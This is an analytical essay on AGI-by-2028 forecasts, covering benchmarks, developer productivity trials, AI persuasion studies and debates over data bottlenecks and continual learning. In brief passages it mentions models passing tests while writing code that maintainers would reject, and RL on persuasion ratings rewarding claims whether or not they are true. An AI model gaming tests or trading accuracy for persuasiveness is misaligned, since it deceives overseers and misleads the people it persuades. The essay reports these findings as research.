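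Many of the failures in 2025 were basic. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the products, missing parts in 36%, and corrupted or unusable files in 18%. Some videos lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes, and a house could change its appearance from one 3D view to the next. The agents got no client comments, and they often couldn't check their work when that required looking at a building or playing a game. Better vision would fix this kind of missing feedback, but examining its plan more closely wouldn't show the clinic company whether it chose the right market.

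### Why are the scores so far apart?

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for a professional | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Common products | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | Designs, 3D models, video, audio |
| What the judges decide | Whether the AI's work is at least as good as the expert's | Whether a client would accept it in place of the freelancer's |
| Feedback during the task | The model's own checks | The agent's own checks |
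| Best score at launch | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Later best score | About 74% | 16.1% |

Length explains part of the gap. If an average project on the Remote Labor Index were like four GDPval tasks in a row, a model with a 47.6% chance of getting each one right would get all four right about 5% of the time (0.476⁴). But the median project is only 1.6 times as long as an average GDPval task, and the same calculation for that length gives 30%.

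The type of work probably matters more. Mazeika and colleagues included a lot of design, audio and video work because earlier benchmarks focused on software, research and writing, where AI was already fairly good. The few projects that agents completed in 2025 were mostly sound editing, image generation, report writing and charts that needed only code.

Neither benchmark provides client feedback, so it can't explain the gap. Mazeika and colleagues left out jobs that involve talking to the client or working in a team, as well as work that "requires waiting to evaluate", such as improving a website's search ranking, where results can take months to appear. An AI could therefore score 100% on both benchmarks and still be poor at the tasks that critics of the 2028 forecast have in mind. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a report for Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect AI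 to become more useful as scores rise, but they consider the tasks too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI can do a whole digital job.

Within such self-contained work, AI seems to be improving at many things at once. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced workers made over 60,000 evaluations of AI on more than 6,000 text tasks derived from a US government database of occupations. AI's abilities rose broadly and continuously, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few narrow areas. Either transfer or better pretraining could produce this pattern. The study also covers only tasks that a language model can attempt in text.

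### Does AI make programmers faster?

Inside a company, AI works with people who supply the context that benchmarks leave out. The best evidence comes from software, where AI also gets fast feedback from tests and slower feedback from colleagues who review its code.

In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks in mature open-source projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly allowed or barred AI use on each task. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI. They had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had reduced it by 20%.

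The developers mainly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so the slowdown is out of date. But their misjudgement is still relevant, because they couldn't tell whether a tool had helped them on tasks they had just finished. This is a good reason to distrust estimates by some Anthropic staff that AI makes them 12 times as productive.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers. The ten who had taken part in the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and the newcomers took 4% less, but the margins of error for both figures include no effect. METR (2026) considers the data unreliable and thinks they probably underestimate the time saved, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers kept some tasks out of the trial to avoid doing them by hand. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

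Leaving out a few such tasks can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and one that takes two hours with AI and 20 without. Together, the ten tasks take 20 hours with AI and 38 without, a saving of 47%. If the developer submits only the first nine, the trial finds no saving. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that newer models probably speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much.

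### A company that tried to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. He measured output by the number of merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before merging it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and nearly 200,000 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

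The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI probably caused only part of this increase. He et al. compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Two other methods give only 1.14 and 1.18, but He et al. think these methods wrongly attribute some of AI's effect to a company-wide trend.

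The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and had doubled after nine months. AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, a gain too small to rule out chance. The difference fits the slowdown that METR found in mature projects, and AI's trouble with work that depends on a lot of context.

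Human reviewers couldn't keep up. The company's total number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received written comments from a person fell from 39% to 21%. The share that AI reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%.

The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, so quality didn't suddenly collapse. But developers reverse a change only if they notice a fault, and code that is hard to maintain may not cause trouble for years. The company was producing more code with less human feedback on each change, and its measure of success didn't reflect the drop in feedback.

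### From lines of code to software people use

More pull requests don't necessarily mean more finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compares developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier, using data on more than 100,000 people on the code-sharing site GitHub. It finds that the tools' effect on output shrinks at almost every stage between writing code and releasing a product.

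| Measure of output | Level with AI tools, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The headline comparison, 180% more commits but only 30% more releases, slightly exaggerates how much of the gain is lost before release. The 180% includes agents that work on their own. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article from MIT's business school, explains that the economists didn't calculate those agents' effect on releases because the agents can't release software. Without them, commits rose by 140%, still far more than releases.

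Demirer and colleagues think human work at the later stages limits the gains. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort at the next. In the production formula that Forethought used for chips and researchers, this corresponds to a ρ of −3 (1 − 1/0.25). If code and human effort had equal weight, even unlimited code would raise the output of the next stage by only 26% (2^(1/3) = 1.26). This ceiling is much lower than Forethought's estimates for AI research, but it would disappear if AI could also review, test and release the software.

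The number of new apps has risen since 2025 in most of the four app marketplaces the economists studied. But total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of the four.

### Is the problem missing feedback or slow organisations?

Slow organisations can explain most of the software results. Reviewers have limited time, and developers need months to learn a new tool. At the company that He and colleagues studied, more code changes got through once AI did more of the reviewing, with no visible rise in reversals. Demirer blames workflows that companies designed before AI, and suggests smaller teams and more staff for the final stages, which companies could arrange without a better model.

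The app figures look more like a case of missing feedback. AI makes it easy to write an app, but not to find out what people want, and a growing share of new apps have almost no users. But people have limited time for apps, so total use might have stayed flat even if the new ones were excellent. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the apps were poor or people hadn't discovered them yet.

A company could distinguish between the two explanations by reorganising its work while keeping the same AI model. If slow organisation is the problem, both releases and sales should rise. If AI is poor at judging what to build, releases should rise much more than sales.

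### Better than expert persuaders

AI has reached expert level at persuasion, even though a program can't check the result. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI models and people tried to change participants' views on British policy in typed conversations lasting about 14 minutes. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after.

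The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies, prepared for about eight hours, and earned bonuses for persuading people. They raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

AI also beat professional fundraisers at asking for money. Participants talked to either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Participants could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person and the AI raised an extra 21.3 pence.

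Feedback didn't help the debaters much. They first got feedback on their persuasiveness in a follow-up study, where 43 of them could see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person and could practise against the AI that had beaten them. After about eight hours of this, their effect rose by one point, which could easily be chance. The AI had benefited indirectly from feedback, because it was instructed to use a strategy that had worked best in earlier experiments.

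The AI's advantage came mostly from its speed. It wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Tying with some of the world's best debaters is still expert performance at a task where success depends on another person's reaction. However, the contest was between strangers and used only text, and the canvassers might do better on a doorstep.

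This is much weaker evidence about delayed feedback, because a rating arrives within minutes and researchers can collect thousands of them. The long-term results were less impressive. Five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, though the human effect was no longer detectable. AI's effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months.

An immediate rating is therefore a poor proxy for a lasting change of mind, and it may be a poor proxy for honest argument too. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell which claims were accurate. A developer who used such ratings as rewards in RL might train a model to make more claims, whether or not they were true.

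### Slow adoption and low capability

Companies can be slow to adopt an AI that can do the work. Patwardhan and colleagues call adoption a lagging indicator, because electricity and computers took years or decades to spread while firms changed their rules and habits. Even when AI could do a job, a hospital may keep a person in it because the law requires a human signature or because it is unclear who would be liable for a mistake.

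Studies of adoption also describe old models. The data from He and colleagues ends in April 2026. If the time horizon doubles every four months, the best models in December 2026 can do tasks about four times as long as the best models could in April.

Fast adoption doesn't prove high capability either. By April 2026, AI had written about 90% of the pull requests at that company, according to its own labels, but people still reviewed two-thirds of them.

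AI companies are a better test of capability because they can use their own models before anyone else and have strong reasons to do so. At Anthropic, a person still supervised all the research that Claude led in August 2026. Slow adoption is unlikely to explain this, which suggests that the models still lacked something their developers needed.

AGI could exist before most employers use it, because AGI is defined by what a system can do. Slow adoption would delay AGI only if AI has to learn from experience in jobs it isn't yet doing.

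## If the feedback must come from the real world, how fast could it be gathered?

Tom Reed (2026), who used to work at the AI policy research centre GovAI, argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AI does have to learn from experience in those jobs, and that automating AI research won't change this. He is writing about superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, which is harder to reach than AGI. But his argument is also relevant to AGI by 2028, because that forecast relies on automated researchers working inside a data centre and quickly making AI good at everything else.

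### Reed's argument

The argument has five steps:

1. People and AI systems get good at most things only through practice.
2. AI companies don't have the data that their models would need to practise most jobs.
3. For most tasks nobody has the data, so a model that learns more from each example wouldn't help.
4. Simulations can't supply it, because some of it comes only from real customers, voters or opponents.
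5. So companies will get the data only by putting AI to work throughout the economy, which is slow and expensive.

The evidence that AI needs practice comes partly from how companies add skills to their models. Mechanize, a start-up that builds practice environments for RL, says each one takes one engineer a week and is meant to fix one failure in a leading model. Reed thinks companies wouldn't need these environments if RL taught general skills. Their use is suggestive, but a company might pay for a skill today even if its models would pick it up for free from other training a year later.

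Reed explains the lack of data by distinguishing text about a task from a record of someone doing it. A model that had read only chess commentary, without the lists of moves that record the games, could explain why the centre of the board matters and still play badly. Programming is unusual because the code on the internet is the work itself. For most other jobs, the internet has plenty of advice but few records of the steps people took. The clinic company's managers could find hundreds of articles about choosing a market, but hardly any would include the emails, spreadsheets and abandoned drafts that a real company produced while choosing one.

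Reed asks how good AI would be at programming if the internet had never existed. He guesses that people would have had to work tens of billions of hours to make up for its absence. Ten billion hours is five million people working full time for a year. He thinks most jobs are now in the position programming would have been in without the internet.

He has two reasons for doubting that simulations can supply the missing feedback. Automated researchers can't tell whether a new model is better at a job unless they see it do the job. Otherwise they would have to rely on tests, and a model can improve at the tests without improving at the work, as happened with code that maintainers would have rejected even though it passed its tests. The essay's title refers to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it.

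Reed's other reason, taken from the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that some information doesn't exist until people act on their preferences. Nobody, perhaps not even the hospitals, knows what hospitals would pay for the clinic company's software until someone offers it to them. Reed compares this to Twilight Imperium, a twelve-hour board game that he spends weeks preparing for, only to find his plans useless after about five minutes of play.

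The need for real-world feedback is a better argument against superintelligence than against AGI. A skilled product manager doesn't know in advance what hospitals will pay, but is good at guessing, testing and adjusting. Similarly, an experienced player can't predict what a new group of opponents will do, but still usually beats a beginner. AGI would need the manager's skill, and it could learn some of that from what other companies' customers did years ago.

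### Davidson's reply

Tom Davidson answers this kind of objection in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). He accepts that existing methods would need a huge amount of data to automate every job, but he expects automated researchers to design a learning algorithm that needs no more data than a person does.

A learning algorithm is the procedure that turns data into skill, and a trained model is the result. Trained models often transfer badly to new tasks. A network that DeepMind's AlphaZero has trained to play chess can't play Go, but the same algorithm can learn Go from scratch. The transformer, the network design behind language models, began as a tool for text but also works for images, sound and robot control. Evolution shaped human learning for life on the savanna, and people now use it for string theory. If Davidson is right, the automated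 researchers need an algorithm that can learn law from about as much data as a law student gets, and they don't need to know how to be a lawyer themselves.

He separates three kinds of data shortage, which have different remedies.

| What is short | Example | Davidson's view |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity: more data of a kind the company already has | More programming exercises of the same difficulty | Not a serious limit once AI does the research, since better algorithms need less data |
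| Quality: better demonstrations of the same skill | Maths solutions by experts instead of students | Harder to improve once AI is better than the experts |
| Coverage: data on skills that are missing altogether | The steps in building a financial model, when the company has only finished ones | The main gap for ordinary jobs, but one that companies could fill within months |

Reed's objection is mostly about gaps in coverage. Davidson would fill them by having 1,000 people in each job record their screens and wear head-mounted cameras. Within four months, AI would have over 300 years of experience of that job (1,000 people × 4 months ÷ 12 ≈ 333 years). He guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion in AI research.

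Davidson concedes that missing data would slow the explosion itself. Existing models learned today's AI techniques from millions of human-written posts and huge amounts of code. No such material exists for a technique that AI has just invented, so AI may use its own inventions less well than ours until it has written the equivalent. Once AI surpasses human experts, companies also can't improve its training data by hiring better experts. Davidson would be surprised if these problems made the explosion take more than twice as long.

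His concession about the period before AI has automated AI research matters more for 2028. He writes that RL still seems to transfer only to a fairly limited extent and that there is much less data on research taste than on coding. If this continues, companies may have to record or construct examples of most parts of AI research, which could delay its automation significantly. He doesn't estimate the delay, but with 25 months left, the forecast leaves little time for one.

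Reed expects this stage to be slow. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, he says that AI development includes skills such as running enormous computing clusters and making their chips, and that much of the knowledge is in people's heads. He thinks that even if every TSMC employee wore a camera and narrated their work, companies would need months of recordings to begin, and their first attempt to use them would fail. He expects such delays to add several years. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice environments for the leading AI companies, told Transformer that the work depends on scarce experts and that rushing it would "just produce slop".

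### Can a data centre produce a better learner?

Davidson's plan requires an enormous improvement in sample efficiency. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million words before adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. A model trained on 100 trillion tokens gets about 500,000 times as much data as a person.

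Making models bigger wouldn't close this gap. DeepMind's Chinchilla study fitted the error of language models with the formula

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

where L is the error in predicting text, N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of data, and the other letters are constants. A developer who makes the best use of a fixed compute budget chooses N and D so that αA/Nᵅ = βB/Dᵝ. If N then becomes infinite, the term A/Nᵅ disappears, and the developer can reduce the data until B/Dᵝ has grown by the same amount. This cuts the data needed by a factor of (1 + β/α)^(1/β). With Chinchilla's values of 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β, the factor is about 8.5. Closing a gap of 500,000 would take a different algorithm.

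Davidson isn't sure that researchers can make training itself as efficient as human learning, but he lists other routes, such as better learning within a session or having AI turn a small amount of real data into a large amount of practice material. He expects some combination to work because automated researchers could try many at once.

Reed doubts that the researchers could tell which candidate algorithm learns better, because they would need varied problems to test the algorithms on, as evolution had. Davidson replies that they could develop algorithms on maths and code, then see which ones also learn World of Warcraft, accounting software and obscure government computer systems. They would keep the ones that did and check them on a few real jobs.

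Davidson needs to show that an algorithm developed with clean feedback will learn well from ten noisy results, but his examples don't show this. Chess and Go both have fixed rules, exact results and unlimited practice. The transformer works on images and sound, but it needed a lot of data for each.

But a developer can simulate noise and delay without knowing anything about hospitals. The developer could take a strategy game, report the wrong winner in 20% of matches, and reveal each result only after 1,000 more matches. A computer could still simulate years of this feedback in a day. A simulated hospital would teach a model false facts about hospitals, but here the developer would discard what the model learned about the game and keep only the learning algorithm. If the algorithm learned quickly in hundreds of very different games with noisy, delayed results, it would be a good candidate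 for real work. So researchers could probably select a learning algorithm without access to the whole economy. They would still have to confirm that it works on real tasks with slow results, which would take months.

### Learning on the job

An efficient learner also needs continual learning, the ability to keep learning skills from experience without losing old ones. AI companies freeze a model's weights before releasing it. A user's corrections can improve the rest of a session because the model can still read them, but they don't change the weights. If a developer trains the model only on new material, it may abruptly lose old skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes the usual workarounds. Developers mix old data with the new, add a small set of extra weights, or give the model a database of notes.

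Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI can't replace most office workers mainly because it doesn't retain what it learns from feedback. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he describes writing with a language model. Its suggestions for the first few paragraphs are bad, so he rewrites them. Its suggestions then get closer to what he wants, but the improvement is lost by the next session. He compares keeping notes between sessions to teaching the saxophone by having each student try once, write down what went wrong and hand the notes to the next beginner. No set of notes would let a beginner play well on the first attempt.

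Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI will learn any office job as well as a person does. One of the people behind AI 2027 replied with even odds by the end of 2028, agreeing that the ability matters but expecting automated AI research to produce it years sooner. Ryan Greenblatt also replied, arguing that people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which RL could imitate. AI is worse at judging its own work and learns less from each adjustment, but he sees these as differences of degree that are already shrinking.

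In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel adds the case of a biologist who has to decide whether dots on her slides are macrophages, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel replies that it wouldn't be worth it, because the model would have to learn how one laboratory prepares its slides, and her next small task would need another model. He also argues that companies wouldn't spend so much on teaching models to use Excel or a web browser if they expected models to learn such things on the job soon. This second argument is weaker, because a company that expects to solve continual learning in 2028 still needs something to sell in 2027.

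A model might be able to learn a job without changing its weights. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel considers whether a model could keep its first six months at a company in its context window, the text it can read at once. At his estimate of 2,000 words an hour, 1,000 working hours come to two million words. Several models can already read one to two million tokens, so the words a new employee hears and reads would nearly fit. Screen images and the model's own reasoning would take up much more space. Models also tend to do worse with very long contexts. Amodei told Patel this may be because companies train them on shorter ones.

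### Are models getting better at it?

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Tests published that year suggest progress in learning within a session, but much less in learning from one task to the next.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) presents sequences of related problems in six fields, including software, sales forecasting and disease outbreaks. In one sequence, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The tables have meaningless names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent may make up to 15 queries per question and scores higher if it uses fewer, so it should improve as it learns these quirks. Halfway through, the tables change, and the agent has to discard some of what it learned.

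Asawa and colleagues ran each system with and without its earlier experience and calculated

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 40% without experience and 55% with it has a gain of 25% (15/60). The highest gain was 25.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the whole history in its context window. When the same model kept notes, its gain fell to 18.2%. A dedicated memory system gained 8.6% and cost the most. Agents often stuck to an early mistake even when feedback showed that their answers were wrong. However, even a perfect learner would gain less than 100% on a test like this, because it would need some queries to explore. The models also date from the first half of 2026 or earlier.

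The *Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) tests agents on professional tasks designed by more than 50 experts. Each task has five levels, which an agent must pass in order, and the later levels build on experience from the earlier ones. The best system cleared 47.7% of levels and finished all five in 23.3% of tasks. A constant 75% chance of passing each level would give almost the same results, 46% of levels and 24% of tasks (0.75⁵). The system therefore shows no obvious improvement from level to level, though harder later levels could hide some. Across 17 combinations of models and software, feedback and revision raised completion by a median of only 5.3 percentage points.

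ByteDance's EdgeBench was more encouraging, since agents there did build on their earlier experience, but they could consult a judge hundreds of times.

Researchers are trying to let the weights change safely. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes Titans, a Google design that adds a small memory network whose weights change while the model runs, mainly in response to surprising input. The same researchers then built Hope, in which some parts of the network change quickly and others slowly. In one experiment, a model learned two rare languages in turn, Manchu and Kalamang. Learning the second normally made it forget the first, but with three levels of memory it kept nearly all of its earlier ability. The largest model built entirely on this design had 1.3 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer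 that the method probably just makes models forget a little less.

Learning within a session may also reduce forgetting. *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, which Stephanie Chan presented at ICML, tests the idea that a model can change only the relevant weights if it correctly recognises its current task.

Even a working method might be expensive for small customers. Companies keep costs down by running one set of weights for thousands of users at once. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* estimates that a single user with personal weights could need over 100 times as much compute per answer. A two-person architecture firm couldn't spread that cost over a large staff the way a big bank could.

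### Does a job need new data?

For many jobs, much of the data already exists but belongs to someone else. Law firms keep drafts with the senior lawyers' corrections, and support departments keep every conversation. An AI company would need permission to use these records, but it wouldn't have to spend years creating them. Reed and Davidson both tend to overlook this case and treat the data for a job as either missing or easy to collect.

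The start-up Trajectory shows how companies might use them. According to Infobae's *La nueva apuesta de exinvestigadores de Apple y Google* (2026), it periodically retrains openly available models on failures in customers' daily work. For one customer, Decagon, which makes AI assistants for customer support, Trajectory studies conversations that the AI had to hand over to a person and uses them to prevent similar failures. The handover gives quick feedback because it marks the failure, and the person's reply may show what the AI should have said.

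Other work leaves only the finished product. A financial analyst's spreadsheet doesn't show which assumptions she tried and rejected, but a recording of her screen would, especially if she explained her choices. Four months of recording could fill this gap, but no recording would show how the clinic company's unbuilt product would have sold.

AGI could probably get most of the feedback it needs from old records and new recordings. These don't show the results of choices people didn't make, but skilled people have never seen those results either. Superintelligence would need more real experiments, so Reed's argument is stronger against superintelligence than against AGI.

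In gathering the data, Davidson is most uncertain about whether companies will share it. A company's records may be its main advantage over competitors, and sellers of AI often promise never to train on them. He expects exclusive deals, in which an AI learns from a company's data and works only for that company. In the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel expects AI companies to offer cheaper access to customers who share their data, or withhold their best models from those who refuse. A few willing employers in each occupation could be enough to teach an AI the general skill, though it would still have to learn each workplace's habits.

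### Results that take time

In "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025), the RL researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that AI should learn mainly from the results of its own actions. They want agents that work towards long-term goals and get their rewards from what happens in the world. A health assistant, for example, could follow a user's sleep and activity for months and learn which advice helped.

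This would replace a grader's opinion with a real outcome, which is much harder to fake, but the learner would have to wait for it. Sutton has since founded a company to build such agents. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" and synthetic data "a big mistake", because the world is vastly more complex than any simulator. If he is right about both, continual learning may come soon, but Davidson's plan to develop it mostly on digital tasks looks less promising.

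An efficient learner needs fewer outcomes, but it can't make them arrive sooner. Davidson's 1,000 workers would provide over 300 years of experience, but no more than four months from each person. If each worker is at a random point in a two-year project, about 167 projects would start and 167 would finish during the recordings (1,000 × 4/24), but none would be recorded from start to finish. To connect an early decision with its result, the AI would also need the company's old files. If those files are good, it wouldn't have to wait two years.

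The wait for feedback matters most when AI changes the situation it is learning about. If ten clinic companies start using AI to set prices, their rivals will respond, and old records won't show how. In the Dwarkesh Podcast essay on learning at work, Patel says that how to learn in a changing world that can't be reset is a known open problem in RL.

Feedback also comes more slowly when mistakes can do serious harm. "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, uses self-driving cars as an example. AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, and its mistakes did no harm. According to Transformer's summary of their argument, developers of self-driving cars have spent decades on a similar cycle of practice and improvement because safety limits the speed of each round.

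Rare errors take a long time to find even when nobody gets hurt. Suppose a hospital will let AI approve drug orders only if it makes a dangerous mistake in fewer than one in 10,000 orders. To be 95% confident of this, the hospital needs about 30,000 orders in a row without such a mistake, since 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ is about 5%. At 100 orders a day, that takes 300 days, and a major change to the model could mean starting the test again.

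But 100 hospitals could finish the test in three days, with pharmacists making the real decisions and the hospitals only comparing the AI's answers with theirs. Developers of driving systems can similarly compare an AI's choices with recordings of human drivers, but recorded traffic doesn't react when the AI brakes or turns. Narayanan and Kapoor's limit therefore applies mainly to work in which AI has to act to find out what happens next. Some office jobs involve a lot of this kind of work, such as negotiating or managing staff, but mistakes in them are usually less dangerous than mistakes on a road.

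### What would have to happen by the end of 2028?

On Davidson's route, several steps must happen in order for AGI to arrive by the deadline. The table works backwards from 31 December 2028. It assumes that automated researchers need six months to find an efficient learner, that recording people at work takes four months, and that the new system needs three months to train, attempt real work and correct its mistakes. The six-month and three-month figures are guesses that assume fast progress.

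| What has to happen | Latest date if each step waits for the last | Latest date if recording starts early |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do nearly all AI research | End of November 2027 | End of March 2028 |
| It has found a learner that needs little data and doesn't forget | End of May 2028 | End of September 2028 |
| Companies have recorded or shared enough work from nearly every cognitive occupation | End of September 2028 | End of September 2028 |
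| The system has learned the jobs and matches skilled people at almost all of them | End of December 2028 | End of December 2028 |

OpenAI hopes to have its AI researcher by March 2028. This timeline could only just work if OpenAI meets that goal, the researcher needs hardly any human help, and employers start sharing data before the learner exists. If finding the learner took a year, AI would have to take over the research by the end of September 2027. The last step also leaves time for only one round of quarterly results.

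Davidson's own timetable is slower. He imagines an explosion that fits many years of AI progress into about one, followed by up to a year for AI to learn most work in competitive industries. Unless those periods overlap, the explosion would have to begin by January 2027 for both to finish before the deadline. Part of the second year would be spent persuading companies to adopt AI. AGI doesn't require that adoption, so it could come somewhat earlier.

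AI companies could also try to reach AGI without an efficient learner, by continuing to add skills one at a time. Suppose that 1,000 occupations each have 200 important failures to fix, and that each failure takes an engineer one week, as Mechanize describes. That is 200,000 weeks of work, or 2,000 engineers for 100 weeks. At $10,000 per engineer per week, it would cost $2 billion. The companies already spend billions a year on outside data, according to Transformer, and AI could do a growing share of the engineering.

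So Reed's picture of one patch after another doesn't by itself rule out 2028. McIntyre's shortage of experts could still slow the work, and some failures would turn up only after others had been fixed. The bigger difficulty is that an engineer can build a practice environment in a week only if someone already knows what good work looks like and can score it. Such environments could cover bookkeeping, contract review and most customer support by 2028, but not decisions like the clinic company's, which nobody can score.

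## What do forecasters expect, and how good have their forecasts been?

To forecast AGI, people have to combine all these uncertainties, from the supply of chips to the supply of recordings from real jobs, into one date or probability. Surveys, forecasting sites and small research groups publish such forecasts. As of late 2026, the predicted dates range from 2027 to the 2100s, partly because forecasters are predicting different things.

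### The forecasts side by side

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) about its strict version of AGI. The median chance they gave that AGI will exist before 2100 was 80%. Assuming that it will, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Someone who held both of the experts' median views would give AGI by 2050 a 40% chance (0.8 × 0.5).

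The AI Futures Project's forecasters are at the other extreme. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed surprised them, and they published new forecasts five days later. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows AI down. A company would rather rely on such a system alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest in the group, had given such a system a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

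In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a post on the blog thezvi, Zvi puts the chance of this milestone in 2027 slightly below 50%. But he would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028, again assuming no slowdown.

| Forecast | What it is about | Conditions | Median or probability | AGI by 2028 above 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts (spring 2026) | Better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | AGI exists before 2100 | 2050 | No |
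| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (spring 2026) | The same | The same | 2047 | No |
| Metaculus (July 2026) | "Weakly general AI", a short list of tests | None | August 2028 | No, because the tests fall far short of AGI |
| Metaculus (July 2026) | "First general AI system", with harder tests that include robotics | None | October 2032 | No |
| Survey of AI researchers (2023), from Sarma and colleagues | Machines outperform humans at every task | None stated | 2047 | No |
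| 80,000 Hours (October 2026) | AI with transformative effects | No major pause | 40% in the next few years, 30% later but before 2036, 30% for everything else | No |
| Lifland and colleagues (November 2026) | Superhuman AI researcher | No deliberate slowdown | Likely in 2027 | No figure for AGI |
| Zvi (November 2026) | Superhuman AI researcher | No slowdown | Just under 50% in 2027 | No figure for AGI |

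None of these forecasts explicitly gives AGI a better than even chance of arriving by the end of 2028. The AI Futures Project's forecast comes closest. If the superhuman AI researcher has a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, AGI would have to follow within a year in 83% of those cases (0.5 / 0.6) for this route alone to give AGI a 50% chance by the end of 2028. Davidson's argument about efficient learners makes such a short gap plausible, but the AI would still have to get data from nearly every occupation in that year.

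Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even among the people most worried about AI, most still think the extreme risks are a few years away. It also quotes Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, saying that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. In 2020, her median date for transformative AI was about 2050.

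### The same survey, 69 years apart

The same AI researchers put the full automation of labour in 2116, 69 years after they expect machines to outperform humans at every task. Companies would need some time to adopt such machines, but hardly that long, so the researchers' answers probably depended partly on how demanding each question sounded.

The medians also depend on the year of the survey. One year earlier, they were 2060 and 2164, so they fell by 13 and 48 years. Sarma and colleagues report a similar shift towards earlier dates in prediction markets and in models based on compute. They also find that people with similar training and the same data, working in the same organisation, often reach very different conclusions.

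Forecasts that keep moving in one direction suggest a mistake. A forecaster who expects to choose an earlier date next year should already have chosen it. Zvi makes this complaint about the reactions to METR's report. He thinks those reactions mostly corrected earlier failures to update. But subtracting a few years from every forecast would be risky, because forecasts can move in either direction. According to Observer (2026), the AI Futures Project moved its date for AGI back to between 2029 and 2032 in February, then its forecasters moved their dates forward again in April, August and November.

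### Where forecasters were too slow

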